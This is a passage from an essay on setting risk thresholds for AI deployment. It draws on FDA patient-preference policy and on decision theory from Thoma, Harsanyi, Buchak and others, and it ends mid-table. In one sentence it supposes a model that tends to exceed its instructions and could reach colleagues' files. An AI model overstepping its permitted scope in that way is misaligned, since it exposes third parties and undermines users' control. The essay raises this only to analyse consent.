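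A lenient limit for pancreatic cancer lets through more useless drugs but rejects fewer effective ones. If half of all candidates work, about 22% of the drugs that pass would be useless, compared with 3% under the customary limit in a trial of the same size. The trial would wrongly reject about 1% of effective drugs instead of 19%. As Montazerhodjat and Lo weigh the harm of each kind of error, the lenient limit reduces the average harm from wrong decisions by about four-fifths.

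However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that 50% of candidate drugs are useless. If nine in ten were useless, the best limit for a trial of that size would fall from about 28% to 8.5%. The analysis also assigns the same harm, 0.07, to every drug, although some have much worse side effects than others.

The calculation behind these limits minimises average loss, so it is risk-neutral, and the limits do not reflect anybody's attitude to risk. The ratio c₁/c₂ is the loss ratio. Patients with pancreatic cancer get a lenient limit because they have little to lose from a useless drug and a great deal to lose from missing an effective one, even if they are no more willing to take risks than anyone else.

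### Limits based on what patients say they want

Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, used patients' own trade-offs instead of disease statistics. They took the weights from a discrete-choice survey of people with heart failure and applied them to a hypothetical device. If the device works, it gives patients an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it works, it raises the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the risk of complications by 10 percentage points.

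Based on their answers, patients on average considered wrongly approving this device 3.5 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Even so, the best limit for a trial with 600 patients in each group was 3.2%, slightly looser than the customary 2.5%. In a trial of this size, 2.5% would be right only for patients who thought a wrong approval was about 4.8 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

Differences between patients mattered much more than the gap between 2.5% and 3.2%. For a risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a heart device, the best limit was 9.4%. A risk-averse group would not want the device even if it worked, so the method would reject it without a trial. Halving the device's added risk of complications raised the average patient's limit to 7.7%, and when the added risk was 15 percentage points, the device was not worth testing at any limit.

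In an earlier paper, *Patient-centered clinical trials*, Chaudhuri, Ho and colleagues (2018) did a similar calculation for weight-loss devices. They reported best limits above 5% for low-risk devices that might work well and below 5% for riskier ones that might work less well.

Like Ben's limit, the survey weights do not separate a dislike of taking chances from a dread of complications. That does not matter for judging whether a patient would want this device, but it means the weights cannot serve as a risk-aversion parameter for a different kind of hazard, such as an AI system.

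### Who answers the surveys and who pays for them

FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), finalized in March, sets out the agency's policy on patient preference evidence for medical devices. It replaced guidance from 2016 and covers decisions from early trials to enforcement, but it doesn't bind FDA or companies. For drugs, there is so far only an international draft, FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026).

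FDA has not replaced its customary 2.5% limit on the rate of false approvals with limits calculated from patients' preferences. Its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, however, allows some designs that are not tied to that limit if the company and FDA agree in advance (*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, 2026).

Preference studies have been slow to spread. According to *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, only five completed device decisions had used them, partly because companies were unsure how to design a suitable study. Their uncertainty is reasonable, because people's stated preferences are unstable.

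The choice of respondents can decide the result. The obesity survey included people with a BMI of 30, although Maestro is only for people with a BMI of at least 35, who may be willing to risk more. The patients at the natalizumab hearing had chosen to come, and many believed that the drug had helped them. Patients killed by a treatment cannot testify, so only Anita Smith's family could speak for her. A heart failure survey that recruited mainly from clinics that implant devices would include too many people who had already accepted a device.

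FDA paid for the obesity survey, but companies have since sponsored more of these studies, according to the agency's 2026 notice. Six device makers and FDA funded the heart failure study, and several of its authors worked for those companies. This isn't evidence that the study was biased, but a sponsor can get a convenient answer by choosing the respondents, describing a risk in the most favourable wording, or leaving out a side effect that patients would hate.

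A company can also withhold an unfavourable result. MDIC's report stresses that companies may decide whether and when to collect preference data, and whether to submit it. If a company commissions three surveys and submits only the most favourable, FDA will be misled even though that survey was conducted honestly. Requiring companies to register every survey before they run it would largely prevent this. AI developers would have the same incentives if regulators let them justify a release by surveying their own users.

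### Whether the same argument works for AI

The argument for letting patients' tolerance set a standard relies on individual choice. When FDA approved Maestro, it could follow the preferences of the more risk-tolerant patients because cautious ones could decline the implant. If Ana and Ben were patients, FDA could approve a treatment at Ana's limit of 2% and Ben could decline it. But the water works cannot supply Ana from an AI-controlled plant and Ben from one without AI control.

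Patients also receive the benefit they take the risk for. Someone on natalizumab risks a brain infection and has fewer relapses in return. With a general-purpose AI model, a programmer may get the benefit while a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital. The programmer cannot consent on behalf of the hospital's patients. Medicine has similar cases. Taking unnecessary antibiotics helps breed resistant bacteria that infect others, and the consent of the person taking them doesn't justify that.

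Consent also has to be informed. In 2006, doctors could give MS patients a rough figure for the risk. For most AI systems, nobody has a comparable figure for serious harm in ordinary use, and a developer may update the model after the user has agreed to the terms. To match the natalizumab programme, a developer would have to explain the known risks again after each major update, record who was using the system, and collect reports of harm. That is feasible for a service with registered customers, but not for a model that anyone can download and run privately.

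Finally, people must be able to refuse without unreasonable sacrifice. Temple notes that MS patients had few alternatives in 2006, so some may have felt they had little choice, but they could still decline. An employee whose company requires her to use an AI agent may have to change jobs to avoid it, and a job applicant may not know that an AI system has rejected him.

AI uses differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

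| AI use | Who bears the main risk | What the user's consent can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Software that adjusts the user's own insulin pump | The user | Nearly as much as with a drug |
| An agent that manages the user's own files and savings | Mostly the user | Most of the risk, if the agent cannot reach other people's accounts |
| A self-driving car | Passengers and other road users | The passengers' share only |
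| Chemical dosing at a water works | Every household supplied | Nothing, since the user is the water works |
| A general-purpose model that can help attackers | Anyone they might attack | Nothing for the victims |

For the first two uses, a regulator could reasonably survey prospective users, set the standard by what an informed group would accept, and require each user's agreement. The 540 people in the obesity survey did not consent for anyone else, because each patient later decided separately whether to get the implant. For the last two uses, the regulator could still survey the public, but households and possible victims of an attack would have no later decision to make. A household that wanted a stricter limit than most respondents would be held to the majority's limit without having agreed to it.

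Many AI systems pose risks both to users who accept them and to other people. A user might let GPT-6.1 Astra work on her own files, knowing that it tends to exceed its instructions, but her consent would not cover colleagues whose files it could also reach. A deployment gate for such a model could set one limit on harm to consenting users, based on the trade-offs they are willing to make, and another on harm to everyone else. A model that met only the first limit could still be offered to enrolled users in a setting where it could not harm anyone else.

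## Deciding on behalf of one user or of a whole population

A user can accept the known risks of a product before buying it. But an AI agent that works with little supervision keeps taking risks after the purchase, for example when a self-driving car changes lanes or a hospital robot decides whether to call a nurse about a symptom. Somebody has to decide beforehand how cautious the agent will be, and on whose behalf.

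### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) describes such a system as a moral proxy, an artificial agent that decides on behalf of a human. It is often unclear who that human is. It could be the individual who uses the system or used to do its job, such as the owner of the car, or somebody who controls many systems at once, such as a designer or regulator. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

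In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second accident saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the certain rescue, and thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. Every life counts equally in the example, so these coordinators, like Ben, are cautious because they dislike the gamble itself.

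An automated coordinator would normally choose differently. According to Thoma, designers usually program or train an artificial agent to maximise the average of some measure of how well it is meeting its goals, which makes it risk-neutral. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* found that most of the language models it tested were risk-neutral too. Thoma argues that a system standing in for a human coordinator should sometimes be cautious, or at least have a risk setting that its users can adjust.

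### Why a designer might want risk neutrality

From the designer's position, Thoma reaches the opposite conclusion. The argument has five premises:

1. The designer settles many choices at once, because every copy of the system follows the same programming.
2. What matters from that position is the combined result, such as the total number of lives saved.
3. The choices are independent, so the outcome of one rescue doesn't change the chances in any other.
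4. Over enough independent choices, the option with the better average almost certainly produces the better total.
5. It would be unreasonable to give up an almost certain improvement in the total for the sake of safety in each separate choice.

The designer should therefore make the system risk-neutral in each choice. Over 100 rescues, always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer attempts succeed, which has a probability of about 0.04%.

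Thoma's other example is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Some drivers would stay, to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such situations, staying kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 and has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

The number of choices needed depends on how far apart the averages are. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue case in which the bolder policy has a 34% chance of saving three people, an average of 1.02 people saved per rescue. Over 100 rescues, that policy would do worse than the safe one about 46% of the time. Bringing that figure below 1% would take roughly 27,000 rescues, and a rescue service may never face so many. When the averages are this close, even a designer has little reason to overrule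 a cautious coordinator.

When deciding for one user and deciding for a whole population lead to very different choices, both approaches have drawbacks. A designer who copies the caution of individual users will almost certainly cause more deaths in total. A designer who ignores that caution imposes one risk attitude on people who can reasonably differ, and gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make. Thoma does not think designers and users can avoid the problem by sharing responsibility, because they would first have to agree whether to consider one rescue or a hundred.

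### One toss or a hundred

Repeating a favorable bet makes an overall loss much less likely if the outcomes are independent, but not if a single event decides them all. For example, a bet on a fair coin that wins you 200 or loses you 100 gains 50 on average. If you take it once, the chance of a loss is one half. If you take it 100 times with separate tosses, you lose overall only if you win 33 times or fewer, as in the rescue case, so the chance is again below 0.1%. If one toss decides all 100 rounds, you win 20,000 or lose 10,000, and the chance of a loss is still one half.

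The last column of the table gives the value of each bet to a cautious person who weights improvements by r(q) = q².

| Bet | Average | Chance of an overall loss | Value to the cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 50 | 50% | −25 |
| 100 rounds, separate tosses | 5,000 | 0.04% | about 4,150 |
| 100 rounds, one shared toss | 5,000 | 50% | −2,500 |

This person refuses the single bet, accepts the hundred separate tosses and refuses the shared toss, all with the same attitude to risk. A designer who is no bolder than the users can therefore reach Thoma's conclusion, provided the designer faces many independent choices.

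Even a small chance of a shared toss matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that one toss decides every round, and otherwise each round has its own toss. The chance of an overall loss is then about 5%, and playing a million rounds instead of a hundred would not reduce it.

### Copies that fail together

Thoma states the independence assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for many of the choices an agent makes once deployed. Whether a pedestrian stumbles in Leeds, for example, is unrelated to whether one stumbles in Bristol. But a pass-fail test for deployment also has to cover flaws in the system itself, which every copy shares.

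Suppose Ben had to decide whether a thousand cities should install the water works system, which has a harm rate of 1% a year. If the failures were independent, release would be worth about 3,200 points to him, even with his strong weighting of r(q) = q⁴, so he would approve it, although he refuses the same system for his own city. If one flaw made all thousand copies fail in the same year, release would be worth about −10,000 points and he would refuse. If shared flaws caused part of the 1% and local accidents caused the rest, he would refuse once the shared part exceeded about 0.23% a year.

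He cannot learn from the city's tests which case he is in, because they measured how often one system fails, not whether a thousand copies would fail in different years or together. To find out, testers would have to look for causes that could affect many copies at once, such as a faulty update, an unusual input that reaches every city, or an attack that works on all of them.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, also use a repeated bet, and suggest that even cautious people may come to act more like risk-neutral ones as AI agents make more choices for them. But they add that automated systems are often correlated with one another, and mention sudden crashes in financial markets dominated by high-frequency trading.

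A regulator could instead average over many systems and many years if the harms were moderate and had unrelated causes, since a good year for one system could make up for a bad year for another. Averaging would not work for a disaster that prevents any later gains. If each of 100 releases carries an independent 1% chance of such a disaster, the chance of at least one is 63%. More releases raise that chance, and no number of successful ones can compensate for the disaster.

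Thoma's argument is therefore a good reason to make an agent risk-neutral in small, frequent choices, but it gives little support to a risk-neutral threshold for deployment. A release is a single decision for everyone the system affects, and the most harmful failures are likely to be those that many copies share.

### Arrow and Lind on spreading risk

Another argument for a risk-neutral state does not require failures to be independent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved in 1970 that a government can ignore the risk of a public project if it divides the gains and losses among enough taxpayers. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* quotes them as saying this holds "not because the government is able to pool investments" but because it spreads each risk across many people.

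Suppose a project gains or loses $100 million on one coin toss, and everybody has an income of $40,000 and a γ of 2. If 10,000 people share the result, each gains or loses $10,000. Each would pay up to $2,500 to avoid the risk, or $25 million in total. If 10 million people share it, each gains or loses $10 and would pay up to a quarter of a cent, or $25,000 in total. The cost of risk to each person is proportional to the square of their share, so spreading the risk over a thousand times as many people makes the total cost a thousand times smaller.

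Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), list three conditions that Arrow and Lind stated:

- the government collects all the benefits and pays all the costs, then passes on the result through taxes;
- the project's returns are independent of people's other income;
- each person's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

They conclude that the theorem applies in very few circumstances. Shares do not shrink if the project is a public good, which everybody receives in full, if it has to grow with the population, or if some of the costs fall on a small group. Returns on basic industries and infrastructure also tend to rise and fall with national income.

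The conditions could roughly hold for an AI system that sometimes miscalculates tax refunds, because the government can repay the people affected at a tiny cost to each taxpayer. The conditions fail at the water works, because the government can't divide a death among taxpayers. They would also fail for a model that many businesses relied on, since an outage would reduce people's incomes just when the government needed more tax to pay for the damage.

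The main objection in Hochrainer and Pflug's *Natural Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments* (2009) concerns catastrophes. Floods in Germany in 2002 caused about €9.2 billion in direct losses, and the government raised more than enough money to cover them, mainly through taxes. Hurricane Mitch did only about $2 billion of damage in Honduras, but that was around $320 per person in a country where more than half the population lived below the poverty line, so additional taxes were not feasible.

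Catastrophes can also do more harm than their cost suggests. A government building a road network on a smaller budget can leave out the least useful roads, but a flood may destroy the most important bridge. Hochrainer and Pflug show that when losses hurt more than equal gains help, even for small amounts, the cost of risk no longer vanishes as more people share it. If each dollar lost mattered twice as much as each dollar gained, the total cost of risk for the project above would be $25 million whether 10,000 or 10 million people shared it. They conclude that governments should be risk-averse in such cases. The economist Steven Shavell points out that when a loss hits everyone, a contract to share it provides no cover, because nobody is left unharmed to pay.

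A state could therefore reasonably be risk-neutral about AI failures it can compensate for and risk-averse about those it cannot. The size of its population does not justify treating both the same way.

### Copying the user or offering a standard tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for agents that act for one user, which they call proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools. OpenAI funded their report.

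A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude. This suits an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, since an assistant much bolder than its user would represent them badly. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the risk attitude or offers a limited range. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to a menu of retirement portfolios. In an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Savers can choose between them, but the broker doesn't offer an all-stock portfolio.

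Which model is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious saver learns that her adviser gambled her pension and won. If she was cautious only because she thought it would get her more money, she has lost nothing. But if she objects to anyone gambling with her pension, the bet itself deprived her of something, and only an agent that copies her attitude to risk would respect that objection.

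Copying is difficult in practice, though, because lottery tasks give unstable results. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore prefer to sort users into broad groups by their self-ratings, which could support a choice between three or four settings.

The models themselves are easier to change. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that further training on multiple-choice questions about financial and operational risks can shift a language model's risk attitude. Getting a model to apply someone else's attitude consistently is harder. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), models playing people from various backgrounds showed plausible risk attitudes in simple tasks, but in complex tasks they gave similar and often unreasonable answers whoever they were playing. Newer models may do better, though they would still need a reliable measure of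 the user's attitude.

Developers can also combine the two models. Clatterbuck and colleagues list five designs between purely copying the user's risk attitude and using a single fixed one, including copying within guardrails and a default that users can partly adjust. The guardrails matter most when other people are also at risk.

### Adjustable settings when other people are exposed

A user-chosen risk setting works well for an agent that manages the user's own savings. But in the lane-changing example, the car's passenger is safe either way. The owner's setting would only determine whether the car endangers a pedestrian or two people in another car, none of whom chose it. In the seminar talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma notes that stopping people from harming others is not usually paternalism. She adds that imposing one risk attitude might still be paternalistic where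 several are reasonable, but only if the choice belonged to the user to begin with. A car owner has a much weaker claim to decide how much danger a pedestrian faces than how much of their own money to gamble.

A setting labelled "cautious" can also endanger other people, depending on what the user wants to avoid. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very averse to being late. To minimise that risk, the car might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. The developer would have to specify which harms the setting covers and prevent users from reducing their own risks by putting others at greater risk.

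Users may even choose settings that leave all of them worse off. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that each car owner might select a setting that favours the car's own passengers, although all owners would prefer that every car gave more weight to others. A mandatory setting would solve that problem. Bold agents can also put pressure on cautious people. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to fast traffic in Chicago, where careful drivers have to speed because driving much more slowly than everyone else is dangerous.

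Adjustable settings also complicate the pass-fail test for deployment. Suppose an office agent leaks a third party's private data in 0.1% of jobs on its cautious setting and in 2% on its bold one, and the regulator's limit is 0.5%. If nine-tenths of jobs use the cautious setting, the average is 0.29% and the agent passes. But people whose data go through the bold setting face four times the permitted risk. Every setting should therefore have to meet the limit on harm to third parties.

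Even then, the setting governs only how an agent acts on the risks it detects. If a shared flaw makes every copy judge a poisonous dose to be safe, even copies set to be cautious may add it. Some systems, such as the one at the water works, cannot offer individual settings.

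## Setting one threshold for people who disagree about risk

When a system can have only one setting, people who disagree about risk have to live under the same limit. Suppose an AI system would benefit everyone in a city equally but could also do everyone the same serious harm. The residents fall into three groups of equal size. The cautious group would accept at most a 0.1% chance of that harm, the middle group 1% and the bold group 5%.

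| Rule | Limit | Who faces more risk than they would accept | Who may lose a system they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.1% | Nobody | The middle and bold groups |
| Median | 1% | The cautious group | The bold group |
| Average | 2.03% | The cautious and middle groups | The bold group |

Requiring unanimity means no one has to accept a risk they refused, but it lets the most cautious people set the limit for everyone. If the cautious group lowered its limit to 0.01%, the city's limit would fall tenfold, whatever the other two-thirds wanted.

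The median limit, 1%, would win a vote against any other limit, as long as people prefer limits closer to their own. The middle and bold groups would outvote any stricter limit, and the middle and cautious groups would outvote any looser one. But the median doesn't reflect how far apart people's limits are, so the cautious group could lower its limit to zero without changing the result.

Every group's limit counts toward the average, but the largest dominates it. If the bold group announced a limit of 20%, the average would rise to 7%, so people have a reason to exaggerate. The result also depends on which kind of average the city uses. With limits this far apart, a statistician might prefer the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three limits, which is 0.8%.

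The city could also average the risk attitudes behind the limits. Suppose all three groups agree that the harm would be 19 times as bad as the benefit would be good. The bold group is then risk-neutral, and the middle and cautious groups weight improvements by about r(q) = q^5.1 and r(q) = q^51 respectively. Averaging the three weighting functions gives a limit of about 0.3%. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to average this way but give cautious people more weight. With weights of a half for the cautious group, a third for the middle group and a sixth for the bold group, the limit would be about 0.2%. A city that promised to follow "the average attitude" could therefore defend any limit from 0.2% to 2%.

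### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a more principled way to combine people's preferences. His theorem has three premises:

- each person's preferences follow expected utility theory;
- society's preferences do too;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.

Economists call the last premise the ex ante Pareto principle because it applies before anyone knows the outcome. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) states that the premises imply a utilitarian social evaluation, in which society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

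Adding up individual utilities leaves no room for society to have its own risk aversion. If a choice affects only one resident, only her utility changes, so society must rank the options exactly as she does. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) objects that people should be more careful when acting for society than in their own affairs, and that Harsanyi's premises rule this out. Many officials see their job as requiring that extra care. But an official who stops a resident from taking a risk that affects only her still owes her a reason.

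The theorem does not say how much weight each person's utility should get, and in the three-group example the weights decide the limit. For people who maximise expected utility, the three limits correspond to loss ratios of 999, 99 and 19. If the city counts the benefit as 1 for each group, it should release the system as long as

3(1 − p) ≥ (999 + 99 + 19) × p,

which gives a limit of 0.27%. If it instead gives each group the same distance between the best and worst outcomes, the limit is exactly the average, 2.03%. People who prefer one of these limits can choose the scale that produces it.

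The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a deeper objection, that utilities inferred from risky choices do not measure welfare. In the example, the harm is equally bad for everybody, and the cautious group's ratio of 999 partly reflects its dislike of gambling. Suppose the accident has already happened and an ambulance can reach only one of two victims, one from the cautious group and one from the bold. No risk remains, and both would benefit equally from treatment. Yet if the benefit of a release counts as 1 for each group, adding up utilities favours the cautious victim by 999 to 19.

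According to *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021), no criterion for evaluating social risks can be rational, respect individual preferences and also ignore people's risk attitudes when there is no risk. Hayashi (2020) proves a related result in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* It seems natural to require that society follow a unanimous preference and become more risk-averse when its members do. Together, these requirements imply that, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same, society's ranking of risks must always match one particular person's ranking.

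Harsanyi's approach also works much better when people agree about the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the outcome is known if the probabilities are given, but not under deeper uncertainty. If two groups both supported a release because each wrongly expected the other to bear the harm, their agreement would be a poor reason to go ahead.

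### Buchak's cautious default

A regulator often doesn't know the risk attitudes of the people it decides for, and the methods for measuring them are unreliable. Buchak proposes a rule for such cases, starting from an example. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. People could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice, because you should not subject him to a risk he might not have taken.

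Buchak's general rule, the Risk Principle, is to use a person's own risk attitude if you know it and otherwise to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. The rule still applies if you learn that most people would choose heat but a sizeable minority would not. Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose favourite flavour you don't know, where it makes sense to go with the majority. A third of a city is surely a sizeable minority, so if the cautious group's attitude is reasonable, the default limit in the three-group example is 0.1%.

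The rule does not require avoiding the worst case however unlikely it is. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, Buchak would use heat. Whichever treatment you choose, you owe the acquaintance a justification if the other would have worked better, and a stronger one if he ends up in intense pain than if he only misses out on relief. This difference explains why a proxy should lean towards caution, but it does not fully explain why the proxy should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude rather than, say, a typical one. Buchak acknowledges the median attitude as an alternative.

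#### What counts as reasonable

Buchak distinguishes reasonable attitudes to risk from merely coherent ones. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but she gives the worst case too much importance. Buchak admits that nobody can draw the line precisely. In later work, which Mogensen quotes, Buchak suggests that the limit is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half.

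Among weighting functions of the form used above, that suggestion corresponds to about r(q) = q^2.6. If the harm is 19 times as bad as the benefit is good, the most cautious reasonable limit would be about 2%. The cautious and middle groups would both count as unreasonable, and a default designed to protect cautious people would expose two-thirds of the city to more risk than they would accept. Ben's attitude at the water works, r(q) = q⁴, would also count as unreasonable, since he cares 15 times as much about the worse half as about the better half.

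A rule of thumb for even chances may be a poor guide to a chance of 1 in 1,000, so these figures should not count heavily against the cautious group. But they show how much depends on the definition of "reasonable". A regulator cannot define it by what most people think, because the default is supposed to protect minorities from the majority. The regulator also cannot rely only on the risks people already accept, because they may have had no choice. Without an independent test, an official who wants a looser limit can declare the strictest attitudes unreasonable.

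#### When delay also does harm

A cautious default can also lead to deaths, and the people whom the system would have saved can ask for a justification too. Suppose the harm in the three-group example is an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and the system would save five people in a year without an accident. If the yearly chance of an accident is 0.2%, the system would on average save about five people a year and kill two. A limit of 0.1% would block it, so about three more people would die each year on average.

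Buchak's principle can take this into account because it applies the same cautious attitude to every option, including delay. Keeping the city's old equipment is not always a safe option like ice. If the old equipment has a 3% chance of causing the same accident, even the most cautious resident should prefer a new system with a 1% chance.

Thoma's survey *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a further objection, from the philosopher Hecht, that gambling on behalf of someone who is badly off may be permissible if it gives them a chance of a minimally decent life. A default that suits a comfortable city may therefore not suit people who urgently need what a new system offers.

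The default can favour extinction when applied to the distant future. Mogensen explains that Pettigrew treats humanity's survival as a gamble that could go very well or very badly. In Pettigrew's simplified model, a sufficiently cautious person who wanted to maximise total welfare would prefer humanity to die out. Pettigrew presents this as a reason to doubt such arguments, not as advice. Mogensen objects that respect for people's risk attitudes cannot support the conclusion, because someone who may never exist has no expected welfare for us to respect.

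### Blessenohl's dilemma

Suppose a regulator knows everyone's risk attitude and wants to respect it. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued in 2020 that this aim can conflict with another plausible one. According to Cibinel's summary in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), it seems that we must sometimes choose either an act that everyone likes less than some alternative or one that is sure to turn out worse than some alternative.

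The ex ante Pareto principle from Harsanyi's theorem conflicts with statewise dominance. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, defines statewise dominance as the principle that if one act results in at least as good an outcome as another whatever happens, then it is at least as good an act.

An invented case shows how they can differ. Ana and Ben now live near different water plants. The city has one experimental AI system with an even chance of working, and can install it at either plant. The other plant will get a conventional upgrade whose benefit is certain. The table shows what each resident would gain.

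| | If the system works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI at Ana's plant | Ana 10, Ben 4 | Ana 0, Ben 4 |
| AI at Ben's plant | Ana 4.8, Ben 10 | Ana 4.8, Ben 0 |

The AI system has an even chance of giving a resident 10 points and otherwise gives nothing. Without it, Ana is certain to get 4.8 and Ben is certain to get 4. Ana goes by averages, so she prefers the system, which is worth 5 on average. Ben is so cautious that he values the same chance at only 0.6, so he prefers the certain 4. Both therefore want the system at Ana's plant. But if a point counts equally whoever gets it, installing the system at Ben's plant is sure to turn out better. The resident with the system gets 10 if it works and nothing if it fails, whichever plant it is in. The other resident gets 4.8 if the system is at Ben's plant, but only 4 if it is at Ana's.

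The problem would remain even if everyone had the same cautious attitude to risk. Mogensen describes two people with identical attitudes, Afryea and Beom-seok, and a choice between two 100-ticket lotteries.

| Ticket drawn | Lottery E | Lottery F |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |
| 90–99 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m |
| 100 | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

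Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer lottery F. It guarantees Afryea $1 million. Beom-seok will probably win nothing either way, and would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. Whichever ticket is drawn, the two lotteries pay the same two amounts, though sometimes to different people, so someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are has no reason to choose F. Mogensen concludes that respect for people's risk attitudes needs some other moral basis, such as respect for their authority over their own lives.

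People disagree about how much authority a risk attitude deserves. Some value safety for its own sake, like the saver who objects to anyone gambling with her pension. But Thoma's survey suggests that if a risk attitude is only a way of pursuing other goals, it might matter as little as a shopper's habit of taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. A resident's refusal to gamble with her life seems more important than that, even if she is cautious only to protect other things.

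Following Ana and Ben's preferences seems right. The city can justify that choice to both of them beforehand, whereas installing the system at Ben's plant would give each of them a prospect they like less, for the sake of a total neither asked for. The dilemma matters less for setting a single threshold than for deciding who bears a risk. When a system helps or harms everyone equally, as in the three-group example, an option that is sure to turn out worse is sure to be worse for each person, so nobody will prefer it. The conflict can return if the city releases the system in one district first.

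### Consent and the problem of a veto

On rights-based views, the first question is whether anyone may expose a person to a risk she has not agreed to. A large total benefit does not settle this, since it may go to other people. Contractualists, who hold that moral rules must be justifiable to each person, disagree about whether to judge this before or after the outcomes are known. Suppose a hospital's AI system cuts each resident's yearly chance of dying from an illness from 10 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, but itself kills 1 in 100,000 residents a year. Beforehand, the hospital can justify the system to every resident, because each one's total risk falls from 10 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Afterwards, it must also answer to the family of someone who would have lived without the system.

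Requiring everybody's actual consent would protect the cautious group completely, but it would forbid almost everything. Every car journey and every delivery of heating fuel puts pedestrians at some risk. If one person in 10,000 refused every imposed risk, the chance that all 100,000 residents of a city would agree to any given activity would be about 1 in 22,000. A veto that applied only to new activities would also favour whatever already exists. If residents could veto the old water equipment as well as the new, the city might have no permitted way to supply water.

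According to Thoma's survey, the philosopher Scharding thinks honouring each individual's risk attitude is unworkable and proposes that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average risk attitude would accept it. This avoids the veto, but the cautious group would lose its special claim against being exposed, and the city would still have to decide which average to use.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that fair exchanges of risk can override it. For example, a pedestrian accepts some danger from other people's cars, and they accept the same from hers when she drives. Hansson requires the exposure to be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Under this condition, the right doesn't give each person a veto, so a driver doesn't need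 permission from every pedestrian.

Under Hansson's condition, the city could adopt a 1% limit for the three groups only if it explained what the cautious group would get in return for facing up to ten times the risk it would choose. The condition does not determine what the limit should be. A share of the benefits, or stricter limits on other hazards that worry the cautious group more, might be enough. The condition is hardest to meet for people such as the victims of a cyberattack, who don't impose comparable risks on the company whose model the attackers used and may gain little from the model.

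However, people with different risk attitudes will also disagree about whether an exchange works to their advantage. A member of the bold group may think the benefits easily justify a 1% risk, while a cautious resident with the same share of the benefits thinks she is worse off. The city chooses a risk-neutral attitude for her if it judges the exchange by average outcomes, but letting her judge it gives her a veto again. Hansson's condition is therefore more useful for ruling out one-sided risks than for choosing between 0.1% and 1%.

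### Searching for a mixture that everyone accepts

Unanimity may be easier to reach if the city can combine several options. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, by Choo, Goldberg and Teh, studies how to find a combination that every stakeholder will accept. For instance, a deployment could send 90% of its traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a more robust one.

In the paper's model, each stakeholder gives every option a score between 0 and 1 and requires a mixture's average score to reach some minimum. The method has no access to these numbers. It proposes a mixture, and stakeholders answer only yes or no. In one example, no single option satisfies all three stakeholders, but a mixture of 25% option A, 60% option B and 15% option C does.

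| Stakeholder | Option A | Option B | Option C | Minimum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
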